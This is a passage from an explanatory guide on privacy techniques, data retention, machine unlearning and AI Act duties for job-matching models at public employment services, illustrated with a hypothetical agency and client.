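Together they are enough for a dot product. Suppose Veldania's service keeps the private key and asks a cloud supplier to score Irma's vector, (3, 1, 2), against the depot job's, (2, 0, 1). The supplier knows the vacancy's numbers but receives only ciphertexts of Irma's. With an absurdly small key (n = 35, g = 36) and random numbers 2, 3 and 4, the calculation looks like this:

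| Position | Irma's entry | Ciphertext | Vacancy's weight | Ciphertext raised to that weight, mod 1,225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse work | 3 | 683 | 2 | 989 |
| Customer contact | 1 | 1,027 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervision | 2 | 954 | 1 | 954 |

The supplier multiplies the numbers in the last column and gets 256 as the remainder. It sends 256 to the service, which decrypts it with the private key and gets 8, the same score as before. The n in this example is 35, which anyone could factor into 5 × 7, so a real n has more than 600 digits.

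The last step of the French matching model would also fit this method. A supplier that knows a vacancy's numbers and the model's learned weights can combine them into one list of multipliers. The score is then the dot product of that list and the job seeker's encrypted list. The supplier would first have to scale decimals up to whole numbers.

### Why ranking and deep models are harder

Paillier encryption lets a supplier add encrypted numbers but not compare them. A supplier holding an encrypted 8 and an encrypted 5 cannot tell which is larger, so it has to return every score for the service to decrypt and sort. That works for Irma's list, but not if the supplier has to act on the ranking itself, for example by contacting everyone who scores above 7.

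Deep models are harder still, because between their weighted sums they have steps such as replacing every negative number with zero, which requires a comparison. Fully homomorphic encryption can add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it can approximate such steps with a series of multiplications. But it supports only a limited number of multiplications in a row, and raising that limit makes the data larger and the work slower. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, needed four multiplications in a row to return raw scores, but 11 to test a score against a threshold. The threshold version makes each stored vector about 2.4 times as large. It is therefore much easier for a service to turn Irma's record into a vector on its own machine and encrypt only the vector.

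### How fast encrypted search has become

Serengil and Ozpinar measured how quickly a program could compare an encrypted vector of 512 numbers with an unencrypted one. With Paillier, it made 0.62 comparisons a second, and each encrypted vector took up 1.02 MB. With CKKS, a fully homomorphic method, it made 26.6 a second and needed 0.43 MB per vector, though the public key took up 45 MB. These measurements contradict the paper's abstract, which calls Paillier and similar methods faster. At these speeds, scoring Irma against 10,000 vacancies would take about four and a half hours with Paillier and just over six minutes with CKKS.

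Newer systems are much faster, partly because they do not compare the query with every record. Isozaki and colleagues sorted 1.39 billion image embeddings into groups. The server scores the encrypted query against the groups, the client decrypts those scores and chooses which groups to search, and the server then scores only the contents of those groups. A search took about six seconds on one graphics processor, excluding network transfer and the client's decryption, and put the right image in the top ten 90% of the time. Each encrypted vector needs about 51 KB, so the whole collection takes 71 TB, while vectors for Veldania's 50,000 clients would take about 2.6 GB.

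*A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compares four schemes on the same hardware. One that encrypts both the stored vectors and the query answered 12 queries a second on 8.8 million text passages, four times slower than unencrypted search. A scheme that also lets the client check the server's answers was 22 times slower than unencrypted search. The strongest scheme, which also hides which group a query concerns, was about 190 times slower in a test with 100,000 passages. The fastest scheme nearly matched the speed of unencrypted search, but the server could still tell which stored items resembled each other.

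On these figures, speed is no longer a good reason to dismiss encrypted search for a register the size of Veldania's. A more serious concern is what the server can observe. In the billion-vector system, it sees which groups each search opens, and Isozaki and colleagues could reconstruct 72% of the links between neighbouring groups from this pattern alone. Adding fixed decoy requests cut this to about 2%. A supplier that noticed one group of clients never came up in searches for warehouse vacancies might guess that its members cannot lift heavy loads.

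### The Dutch trial with encrypted incomes

Secure multi-party computation, which often uses homomorphic encryption, lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Utrecht University's *Cryptographic techniques*, a guide for researchers, recommends it as a way to build privacy into a project's design.

The Dutch agency UWV, which pays unemployment benefit and is also the public employment service, tried it with SVB, which pays state pensions. They wanted to find pensioners who were entitled to an income supplement but had not claimed it. SVB knew who lived together, and UWV knew their incomes. TNO's *A targeted, yet privacy-friendly approach for battling poverty* (2021), by the research organisation that designed the system, describes the main steps:

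1. SVB sends UWV a list of the people it wants to check.
2. UWV encrypts their incomes with Paillier, keeps the private key and sends SVB the ciphertexts.
3. SVB estimates net incomes and adds them up for each household, still in encrypted form.
4. The two agencies exchange masked values until SVB learns whether each household is below the income threshold, and nothing else about its income.

The last step works around Paillier's inability to compare numbers. TNO explains the masking with an income, a, that can only be 0 or 1. SVB tosses a coin to decide whether to ask UWV to decrypt a or 1 − a. UWV sees a 0 or a 1 but does not know which value it has decrypted. SVB knows how the coin landed, so it can work out a.

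The method still revealed the list of people to UWV. It was also slow, taking just under ten hours to process invented data on 8,000 people. That is acceptable for a letter campaign but not for a job seeker waiting for a list of vacancies. The agencies then ran a pilot with real data, for which they selected a thousand households, according to Computable's *SVB tevreden over data pilot met UWV tegen armoede* (2023). TNO's *Authorities learn with NICPET to seize opportunities of secure data sharing* (2023) calls the trial a success, but a TNO consultant found organising the collaboration one of the trickiest parts.

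### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area in which a processor works on readable data. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory, so the supplier's administrators and other programs on the machine cannot read it. Software in an enclave usually runs at close to its normal speed, which makes enclaves more practical than homomorphic encryption for training and for deep models.

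The service needs proof that the distant machine really has an enclave and runs the right program. It gets this through attestation:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave.
2. It puts the fingerprint in a signed report.
3. The service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and the fingerprint against that of the program it approved.
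4. If both are correct, the service sends the key that decrypts the records.

Intel signs these reports with a global key that it manages, while each AMD chip signs with its own key, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026). In both cases the service must trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, stresses that attestation proves which code was loaded but not that the code is correct. If the approved program writes Irma's lifting limit to an ordinary log file, the enclave will not stop it.

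Researchers have also broken the protection itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a memory module and its slot. Both work because the same data at the same memory address always produce the same ciphertext, much as repeated entries can reveal the contents of an encrypted health field. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers some protection.

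AMD's design assumes that the company hosting the machine will not attack the hardware, but this is usually the same company whose software the enclave is meant to keep out. An enclave therefore protects better against a curious administrator than against a supplier that is determined, or legally compelled, to open its own machines.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. A chip derives its signing keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it could forge attestation reports. A service should ask which processors its supplier uses, and should not send decryption keys to any that have a known flaw of this kind.

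### Federated learning

In federated learning, the model travels to the records. Suppose Veldania's service and two foreign ones, B and C, want to train a matching model together. In each round:

1. A coordinator sends all three services the current model.
2. Each service trains it briefly on its own records.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model's weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more influence to services with more records, and updates the model.

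TNO's *Federated learning* argues that the data cannot leak from a central database because federated learning does not use one. But a model update can also reveal data, for example if a weight changed only because of one sign-language interpreter's record.

Secure aggregation, a form of multi-party computation, hides the individual updates. Each pair of services agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With pairwise numbers of 7, 3 and 5, the updates to one weight might look like this:

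| Service | Records | Change to the weight | Contribution to the average | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veldania | 20,000 | +0.4 | +0.20 | 10.20 |
| B | 10,000 | +0.2 | +0.05 | −1.95 |
| C | 10,000 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −8.05 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets the correct average, +0.20, without learning any service's contribution. The finished model can still retain information about the interpreter.

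*Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching* (Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, designed for five public employment centres in Veneto, Italy. The paper measures performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of suggested matches that were right with the share of true matches the model found. The simpler version, in which each centre trained its own model and the models voted, scored 0.9007, against 0.9012 for one model trained on all the data. A neural network trained in rounds like those described above scored 0.788, against 0.828 with pooled data.

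These results are weak evidence of how well the model would work for real job seekers. A formula based on attitude, skills, distance and features of the employer produced the "correct" matches, and the paper's limitations section describes the candidate profiles as synthetic too. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 78% of the test pairs counted as matches. If so, a program that always answered "match" would score about 0.88. Each centre's own model scored between 0.899 and 0.901, so the centres gained almost nothing by working together. The pilot should be a better test, because it will compare the model's suggestions with actual placements.

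Other research applies federated learning to the labour market without matching individuals. *Convergence-aware Clustered Federated Graph Learning Framework for Collaborative Inter-company Labor Market Forecasting* (2024) forecasts companies' labour supply and demand. In *An LLM-Powered Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Scalable Labor Market Analysis* (2025), Ji and Ying extract occupations, skills and salaries from text. They report better results than with centralised training, which is surprising because pooled data contain at least as much information.

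### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result that other people see. The software adds random noise, so the same data can give slightly different results each time. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for any set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

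Suppose D contains Irma's record and D′ does not. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no result is more than 2.72 times as likely with her record as without it. This limits what anyone can learn from the result. An employer might suspect that Irma was among the people with health limitations whose records trained a model:

| ε | Employer was 10% sure; can now be at most | Employer was 50% sure; can now be at most |
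|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% sure | 52% sure |
| 1 | 23% sure | 73% sure |
| 3 | 69% sure | 95% sure |
| 8 | 99.7% sure | 99.97% sure |

A service that advertises "differential privacy" with an ε of 8 is promising very little, although real attacks usually achieve less than the theoretical maximum. The parameter δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. Publishing the whole record of one person picked at random from 400,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 1/400,000, so δ should be much smaller than that.

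The guarantee does not cover general patterns that a model learns from thousands of other people, even if an employer applies them to Irma.

To train a model with differential privacy, the software limits how much each record can change the weights and adds noise to the sum of those changes. It also tracks the total privacy loss, ε, because each further use of the records reveals a little more. The limits and noise make membership inference harder but reduce the model's accuracy.

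Small groups lose the most, as a simple count shows. Suppose Veldania's service publishes placement rates with an ε of 0.1. The usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people, whatever the size of the group:

| Group | Clients | Placed | Typical error in the placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers | 3,000 | 1,140 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Sign-language interpreters | 40 | 16 | 35 percentage points |

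The interpreters' figure is useless. Raising ε to 1 reduces the error to 3.5 points but weakens privacy. Models have the same problem. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. When trained this way, for example, a program that guessed sex from photographs was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones. A service should therefore measure the loss of accuracy separately for each group, as it would when testing for discrimination.

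The Italian project reports that adding differential privacy with an ε of 1 lowered its F1 score by only 0.0001, but it added too little noise to show that privacy has so small an effect. Kuznetsov and colleagues used noise of 0.0323 times the cap on each centre's update. The standard formula for their ε and δ requires about 5.3 times the cap for a single round, and they trained for 30 rounds. They also intended to hide each centre's entire dataset, and with only five centres, enough noise to do that would probably ruin the model.

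Job seekers can also add the noise themselves, before anyone else sees their profile. In *Self-Determined Reciprocal Recommender System with Strong Privacy Guarantees* (2021), a candidate's profile becomes a string of ones and zeros, and the candidate's software flips each one with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/k)), where k is a setting of the encoding. The recruiter then calculates the dot product of the altered profile and the job's profile. Irma could plausibly deny any entry and would not have to trust a central service, but her profile would be very noisy. If she has 10 of 200 possible skills, with one digit per skill (k = 1) and an ε of 1, the recruiter would see about 58 skills, of which only about seven are hers.

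Differential privacy is better established for statistics than for matching. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) describes how LinkedIn used it to publish labour market trends during the pandemic without exposing individual members.

### The duties that remain

None of these techniques provides a legal basis. In the Dutch trial, SVB would learn only which households were below the threshold, and it described the technique as GDPR-compliant. But according to an SVB presentation, the exchange with UWV had no legal basis, and the pilot required a ministerial regulation, which the data protection authority reviewed. The regulation, published in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2022), gave SVB a temporary task for the pilot.

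A later draft decree on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, would have UWV give SVB people's names, contact details and citizen service numbers directly, for the same purpose. Direct exchange is simpler and faster, but the trial makes it harder to argue that SVB needs readable data on everyone it checks, because data minimisation favours the method that discloses less if it works as well.

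| Technique | Duty it helps with | What the service still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Security, especially with a supplier abroad | Which fields it needs, and who may use the private key |
| Secure enclave | Security, and checking what a supplier runs | The same, plus the risk of known attacks |
| Multi-party computation | Minimisation when two bodies combine data | A legal basis for the calculation and for using its result |
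| Federated learning | Minimisation, because records stay where they are | A legal basis for each service's training, and who is responsible for the shared model |
| Differential privacy | Security of published results, and evidence that a model is anonymous | A legal basis for training, and accuracy for small groups |

Article 32 allows a service to take cost into account when choosing security measures. Veldania's service will rarely need homomorphic encryption if it scores its clients on its own well-protected machines, but it has a much stronger reason to use this encryption if a foreign supplier searches its embeddings.

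Purpose limitation also applies to encrypted matching, just as it does to ordinary matching. In the Paillier example, the supplier multiplies whatever encrypted numbers it receives by whatever weights the service chooses. If the numbers were Irma's cancelled appointments and missed interviews, the same steps would produce a suspicion score for benefit checks, and the supplier could not tell the difference. The service can control this at decryption by having the device that holds the private key check the purpose of each request. A decrypted score affects Irma in the same way as one calculated without encryption, so the service must also explain it to her and comply with Article 22.

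## Retention, deletion and impact assessment over a model's life

Veldania's service has to decide when to delete Irma Holt's record, however well it encrypts it. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), a controller may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The article allows longer storage solely for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, with safeguards. It sets no time limit in years, so the controller or a national law has to set one.

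### How much history a model needs

Long histories are useful to developers because they contain more people in rare occupations and may cover a recession, when employers hired differently. But wages, skills and employers change, and a model trained on old placements may favour jobs that hardly exist any more.

Suppose Veldania's service trains four versions of its model, each on 40,000 placements, and tests them on placements from 2025. The results are invented:

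| Placements drawn from | Share of test cases where the right job is missing from the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 21.3% |
| 2022–2024 | 21.0% |
| 2020–2024 | 21.2% |
| 2016–2024 | 22.1% |

The first three results are too close to tell apart, but the longest period is probably worse. A model trained on all 360,000 placements from those nine years might match the others, but it would use nine times as many records. Three years would be a defensible choice. The service could keep older placements only for rare occupations, and keep data from the last recession as a table of hiring rates by occupation and month.

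Permission to keep data longer for another purpose does not extend to training a model. CNIL retention guidance (2026) says that employers and recruitment intermediaries in France may keep a rejected candidate's file for five years after the post is filled, as evidence in case of a discrimination claim. An agency that still has the file in the fourth year for that reason may not train a model on it merely because it has the file.

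### Twenty years in France, seven in Austria

National law allowed France Travail to keep the 20 years of data that attackers reached in 2024. An older version of the Labour Code, translated in French Business Law's *Article R5312-44*, capped retention at 20 years from the end of registration, unless a shorter period applied. For people who had used the online service without registering, the limit was 13 months after they stopped using it. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament traced the 20-year rule to a June 2016 decree and urged the government to reconsider it.

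Old records can be useful to the people in them, for example to prove past unemployment when they claim a pension. That would justify keeping the dates of registration and benefit, but hardly a telephone number or a list of job preferences. A service also does not have to keep everything for the maximum period the law allows.

The CNIL fined France Travail over security rather than retention, but it also enforces storage limits. In January 2026 it sanctioned the telephone company Free Mobile, which still held data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier. Mondaq reports that the company had not finished introducing its deletion system and did not distinguish between its purposes for keeping the data.

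JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* sets out more detailed rules for Austria's employment service. The service keeps a person's basic record until ten years after they reach pension age and qualify for a pension. It must delete data collected for support and placement no later than seven years after the case ends, unless it needs them for a legal claim or another law requires longer storage. This second limit is the important one for a matching model. The statute also lets the service use coded data for labour market research until ten years after pension age, and removes the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection for those data. A model that scores individual clients would be hard to classify as labour market research, for the same reason that it does not fit the GDPR's description of statistics.

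Deleting too early can also be unlawful. Pôle emploi, France Travail's predecessor, treated its documents as public archives in an instruction, and the CNIL (2025) warns social housing bodies that destroying public archives without following the procedure is a criminal offence. In the same advice, the CNIL recommends automatic deletion where technically possible. Automatic deletion needs a way to pause it, for example while a complaint is pending. In a case before Austria's Datenschutzbehörde, a contractor of the employment service deleted a woman's data while her complaint that she could not access them was pending. The regulator held the employment service responsible for violating her right of access.

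### One record and its deletion dates

Suppose Irma finds work and Veldania's service closes her case on 31 March 2027. The service retrains its model on the first day of each month, using the last three years of placements.

| Copy | Rule | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, health limitation and adviser's note | Six months after the case closes | 30 September 2027 |
| Rest of the placement file | Three years after the case closes | 31 March 2030 |
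| Last training copy | End of the month in which the service made it | 31 March 2030 |
| Last model trained on her record | Replaced after a month, then archived for a year | 1 April 2031 |
| Backups | Overwritten after 90 days | 29 June 2030 |
| Access log | One year after each entry | 31 March 2031 |

Embeddings should disappear with the text they came from. Benefit records have a separate purpose and probably a longer period under social security law.

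The service keeps the archived model for a year after deleting the file, which lets it investigate a complaint about an old ranking. If the model contains personal data, the service has to justify this longer storage period. Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted file. To prevent this, the service can keep a list of client numbers for recently deleted files, delete those files again after any restoration, and remove each number from the list after 90 days.

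The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) allows developers to keep training data for maintenance or improvement once they no longer need it for daily work, provided they store the data separately and restrict access. A developer can almost always imagine a future improvement, so this exception needs an end date too. Veldania's service does not need the exception, because it can build a new training copy from the register each month.

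### When a job seeker objects or asks for erasure

Article 21 lets people object, for reasons relating to their particular situation, to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several cases, including when the controller no longer needs the data, when it processed them unlawfully and when an objection succeeds. This right does not apply where the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest.

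The service can refuse to erase Irma's whole file while she is claiming benefit, because it needs the file to support and pay her. It would be harder to refuse to remove her from the training data. She might object because her former colleagues at the service could recognise her career in the training copy. The service may answer that training is part of its public task, but with 40,000 other records it would struggle to show a compelling need for hers. It would have a better argument if thousands of people objected and the model became measurably worse.

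Pavel Dorn left the service in 2017. If the service trains only on the last three years of data, it no longer needs his placement history for the model. It should have deleted the history without waiting for him to ask, unless another purpose still required it.

The service normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. Austria's statute schedules deletion for one or two dates a year and rules out any claim to earlier erasure. This saves work, but the delay is easier to defend for records whose retention period has just expired than for the records of someone who objects because the data are causing harm.

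To remove Irma from a pseudonymised training copy, the service looks up her code in the separate table. If it had destroyed the table, it might be unable to find her. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), controllers need not keep identifying data just to answer people's requests, but they must let people supply information that would help find their records. The CNIL also recommends that controllers tell people whether they interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model, and how they are responding.

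Timing matters more for training than for most uses of data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) points out that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal includes an unconditional right to object to AI processing based on legitimate interests, but this right would achieve little if people heard about the training only afterwards. Veldania's service could announce each new use of its records 30 days before training starts and include the opt-out in the same message.

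### Whether the trained model has to change

After deleting Irma's record, the service can leave the model unchanged if it is anonymous, but if the model contains her personal data, her rights extend to it. By default, the CNIL expects a controller that still has the training data to retrain the model, though the controller may handle several requests in one scheduled retraining.

| Method | What happens to Irma's data | Main drawback |
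|---|---|---|
| Retrain at once | The new model never reads her record | Expensive for large models |
| Retrain on a schedule | The same, after a delay | The old model remains in use until then |
| Retrain one part of a divided model | The affected part never reads her record | Less saving when many people ask |
| Approximate unlearning | Software changes the weights to reduce her record's influence | Hard to prove that nothing remains |
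| Filter the output | The model is unchanged, but the tool withholds her data | Someone with the weights can avoid the filter |

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records without retraining the whole model. The more reliable method uses several models instead of one. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) split the training data into separate groups, trained a model on each and combined the models' answers. To forget a record, they retrained only the model that had used it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on a set of images.

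The saving depends on how many requests arrive together. With ten groups, one request affects one group. If 30 people make requests in the same month, the expected number of affected groups is 10 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 9.6, so the service might as well retrain everything.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation but is much less certain to work. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on language models. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantisation, a routine step that stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, they retained 83%, because the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. These results do not rule out better methods. The CNIL describes research in the field as promising, but in January 2026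 it still named retraining and filters as the two main practical solutions.

A request does not always require retraining. The regulator weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer. In one of its examples, the developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model that gives correct information about public roles. In another, the developer must in principle offer a solution because a model for insurers reveals how much a claimant received in a settlement. An adviser's remark about Irma's back is much closer to the second example.

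Filters can help until the next training run, but a filter that blocks only the names of people who objected can reveal who they are. If the tool does not complete a sentence about Pavel but completes one about anyone else, an attacker can guess that he was in the training data. The CNIL therefore prefers general rules that remove personal data about everyone.

Veldania's small scoring model doesn't need the more complicated methods, because the service retrains it every month. For its language model, the service could use advisers' notes to train only an adapter, then discard and replace the adapter when someone's objection succeeds. Deletion is easier still for a search tool that retrieves notes from a database, because deleting a note and its embedding removes them from future answers.

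### What Austria lost by deleting AMAS

Deletion can also destroy a lawful project. The Austrian employment service won its dispute over AMAS on 1 September 2025 because the court found that advisers kept full authority over decisions. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) concludes that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but deletion had already left no tool to use.

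The service's head, Johannes Kopf, says that the regulator's 2020 order also covered storage, so that autumn the service had to delete everything it had developed for AMAS. This destroyed almost all of the work, worth about €2.5 million, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. The first court ruling in the service's favour came on 18 December, at most a few months later. Kopf ruled out reviving the project, saying that too much time had passed and that AI would probably be used today instead of the old regression calculations. The tool would therefore have lost some of its value with age even if the service had kept the files.

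A service facing such an order should ask whether it can lock the personal data until the appeal is over instead of deleting them, since the GDPR lets a regulator restrict processing as well as order erasure. The service should also store its source code, test plans and documentation, which normally contain no personal data, separately from client records. It can then delete every client's history and still rebuild the model if it wins the appeal.

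### Impact assessment and data protection by design

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to build the GDPR's principles into the system when choosing the technology and to keep applying them while the system is in use. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each purpose.

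The CNIL strongly recommends an impact assessment when an AI project meets two of five criteria: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, combined datasets and innovative technology. A matching model trained on job-seeker records could easily meet all five. Denmark's Datatilsynet (2024) told municipalities that using AI almost always requires an assessment, and that they must carry it out during planning and development.

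Veldania's service could combine the two duties in one process:

| Step | Decision to record |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | The measure of success, the target and the uses the service rules out |
| 2. Choose the method | Why fixed weights or a search form would not be enough |
| 3. Choose the data | Sources, fields, years, legal basis and any Article 9 exception |
| 4. Run a pilot | What each doubtful field contributed, and when to stop adding records |
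| 5. Assess the risks | Who could be harmed, how badly and how likely, including through discrimination or a leak |
| 6. Choose the measures | A responsible person, a budget and a completion date for each |
| 7. Decide whether to launch | The data protection officer's advice, the remaining risk and the name of whoever accepts it |
| 8. Review | Which changes require a new assessment, such as a new field, prompt or use |

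At step 5, the service should ask job seekers or their representatives for their views, because they may know of harms that developers overlook, such as an adviser treating a low score as a sign of low effort. If a high risk remains at step 7, Article 36 requires the service to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

France Travail failed at step 6 because it never introduced security measures that its own assessments had identified. Writing a long assessment does not prevent this. The assessment of Microsoft's office assistant Copilot by Statens It (2026), the Danish state's IT agency, has 245 pages, but a reader would need the completion dates to know whether anyone had carried out its measures. Veldania's service could program its release system to block any new model until someone has tested each measure and recorded the result.

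Austria's statute exempts the employment service from impact assessments for the processing that the statute covers. Article 35(10) of the GDPR permits this where the legislature carried out a general assessment when adopting the law. The exemption avoids repeating the same analysis for a routine register, but it is much harder to justify for a new model, because a parliament that approved a list of data types could not have known how often advisers would follow the model's score.

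### Which employment systems are high-risk under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the areas in which AI systems count as high-risk. One is employment, including systems for recruiting or selecting people, placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Another covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The annex does not mention public job matching by name, so the answer depends on what the system does:

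| System | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for an employer | High-risk |
| Shows a job seeker a ranked list of vacancies | Disputed |
| Decides which support group a client enters | Probably high-risk, if the group determines access to essential services |
| Selects claimants for checks | Probably high-risk if the result is used to reduce or stop benefits |
| Extracts required skills from a job advertisement | Probably not high-risk |

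Irma's list is the hard case. A list of vacancies chosen for one person works much like a set of targeted advertisements, and both affect who hears about a job. A service could still argue that the model selects jobs for a person rather than people for a job, but that argument no longer helps if the service also uses the scores to decide which candidates to contact for an employer.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The Commission stresses that its examples are not exhaustive. Addleshaw Goddard explain that, under the draft, human involvement in a decision does not affect the classification. The Austrian service successfully argued that its advisers had the final word, but that argument would not take a similar tool out of the high-risk category.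 The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people. A matching score is profiling, so a service that falls within Annex III cannot use this exemption. Until the position is clearer, Veldania's service would be wise to treat its matching model as high-risk.

The main duties apply from 2 December 2027, although some systems already in use have more time under a transitional rule. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, make it record events automatically, design it for human oversight, and test its accuracy and security. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell people when it is used in decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental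 rights before first use. They can build on their data protection impact assessment, but they must still assess fundamental rights if Austria exempts them from the data protection assessment.

### Where the AI Act pulls against deletion

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If Veldania's service gives each of its 50,000 clients a new list of 20 vacancies every day, it will log a million recommendations a day and about 180 million in six months. The log would show the service's estimate of what each person could do, and how that estimate changed from week to week.

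The Act does not require a matching system to copy the whole record into each log entry. A client code, the model version, the vacancies shown and the time would usually be enough to trace a fault. If the service needs the inputs to explain a score, it can keep only the reduced set that the model read. Someone who asks for erasure during those six months may have to wait, because Article 17 does not apply where a law requires the service to keep the data, but after that the service needs another reason to keep it. The provider must keep technical documentation for ten years, but it can describe the training data without including anyone's record.

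The Act also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. A well-chosen sample of 40,000 people can be more representative than 400,000 old placements, so this requirement does not justify keeping everyone's records. Objections can still distort the sample. If 8,000 of the 40,000 people are over 55, and 10% of them object to training compared with 1% of the others, the share of people over 55 falls from 20% to 18.5%. The service can correct the share by giving each remaining record in that group 10% more weight. It cannot correct for differences between the people who objected and those who did not, and it can no longer measure those differences after deleting the records.
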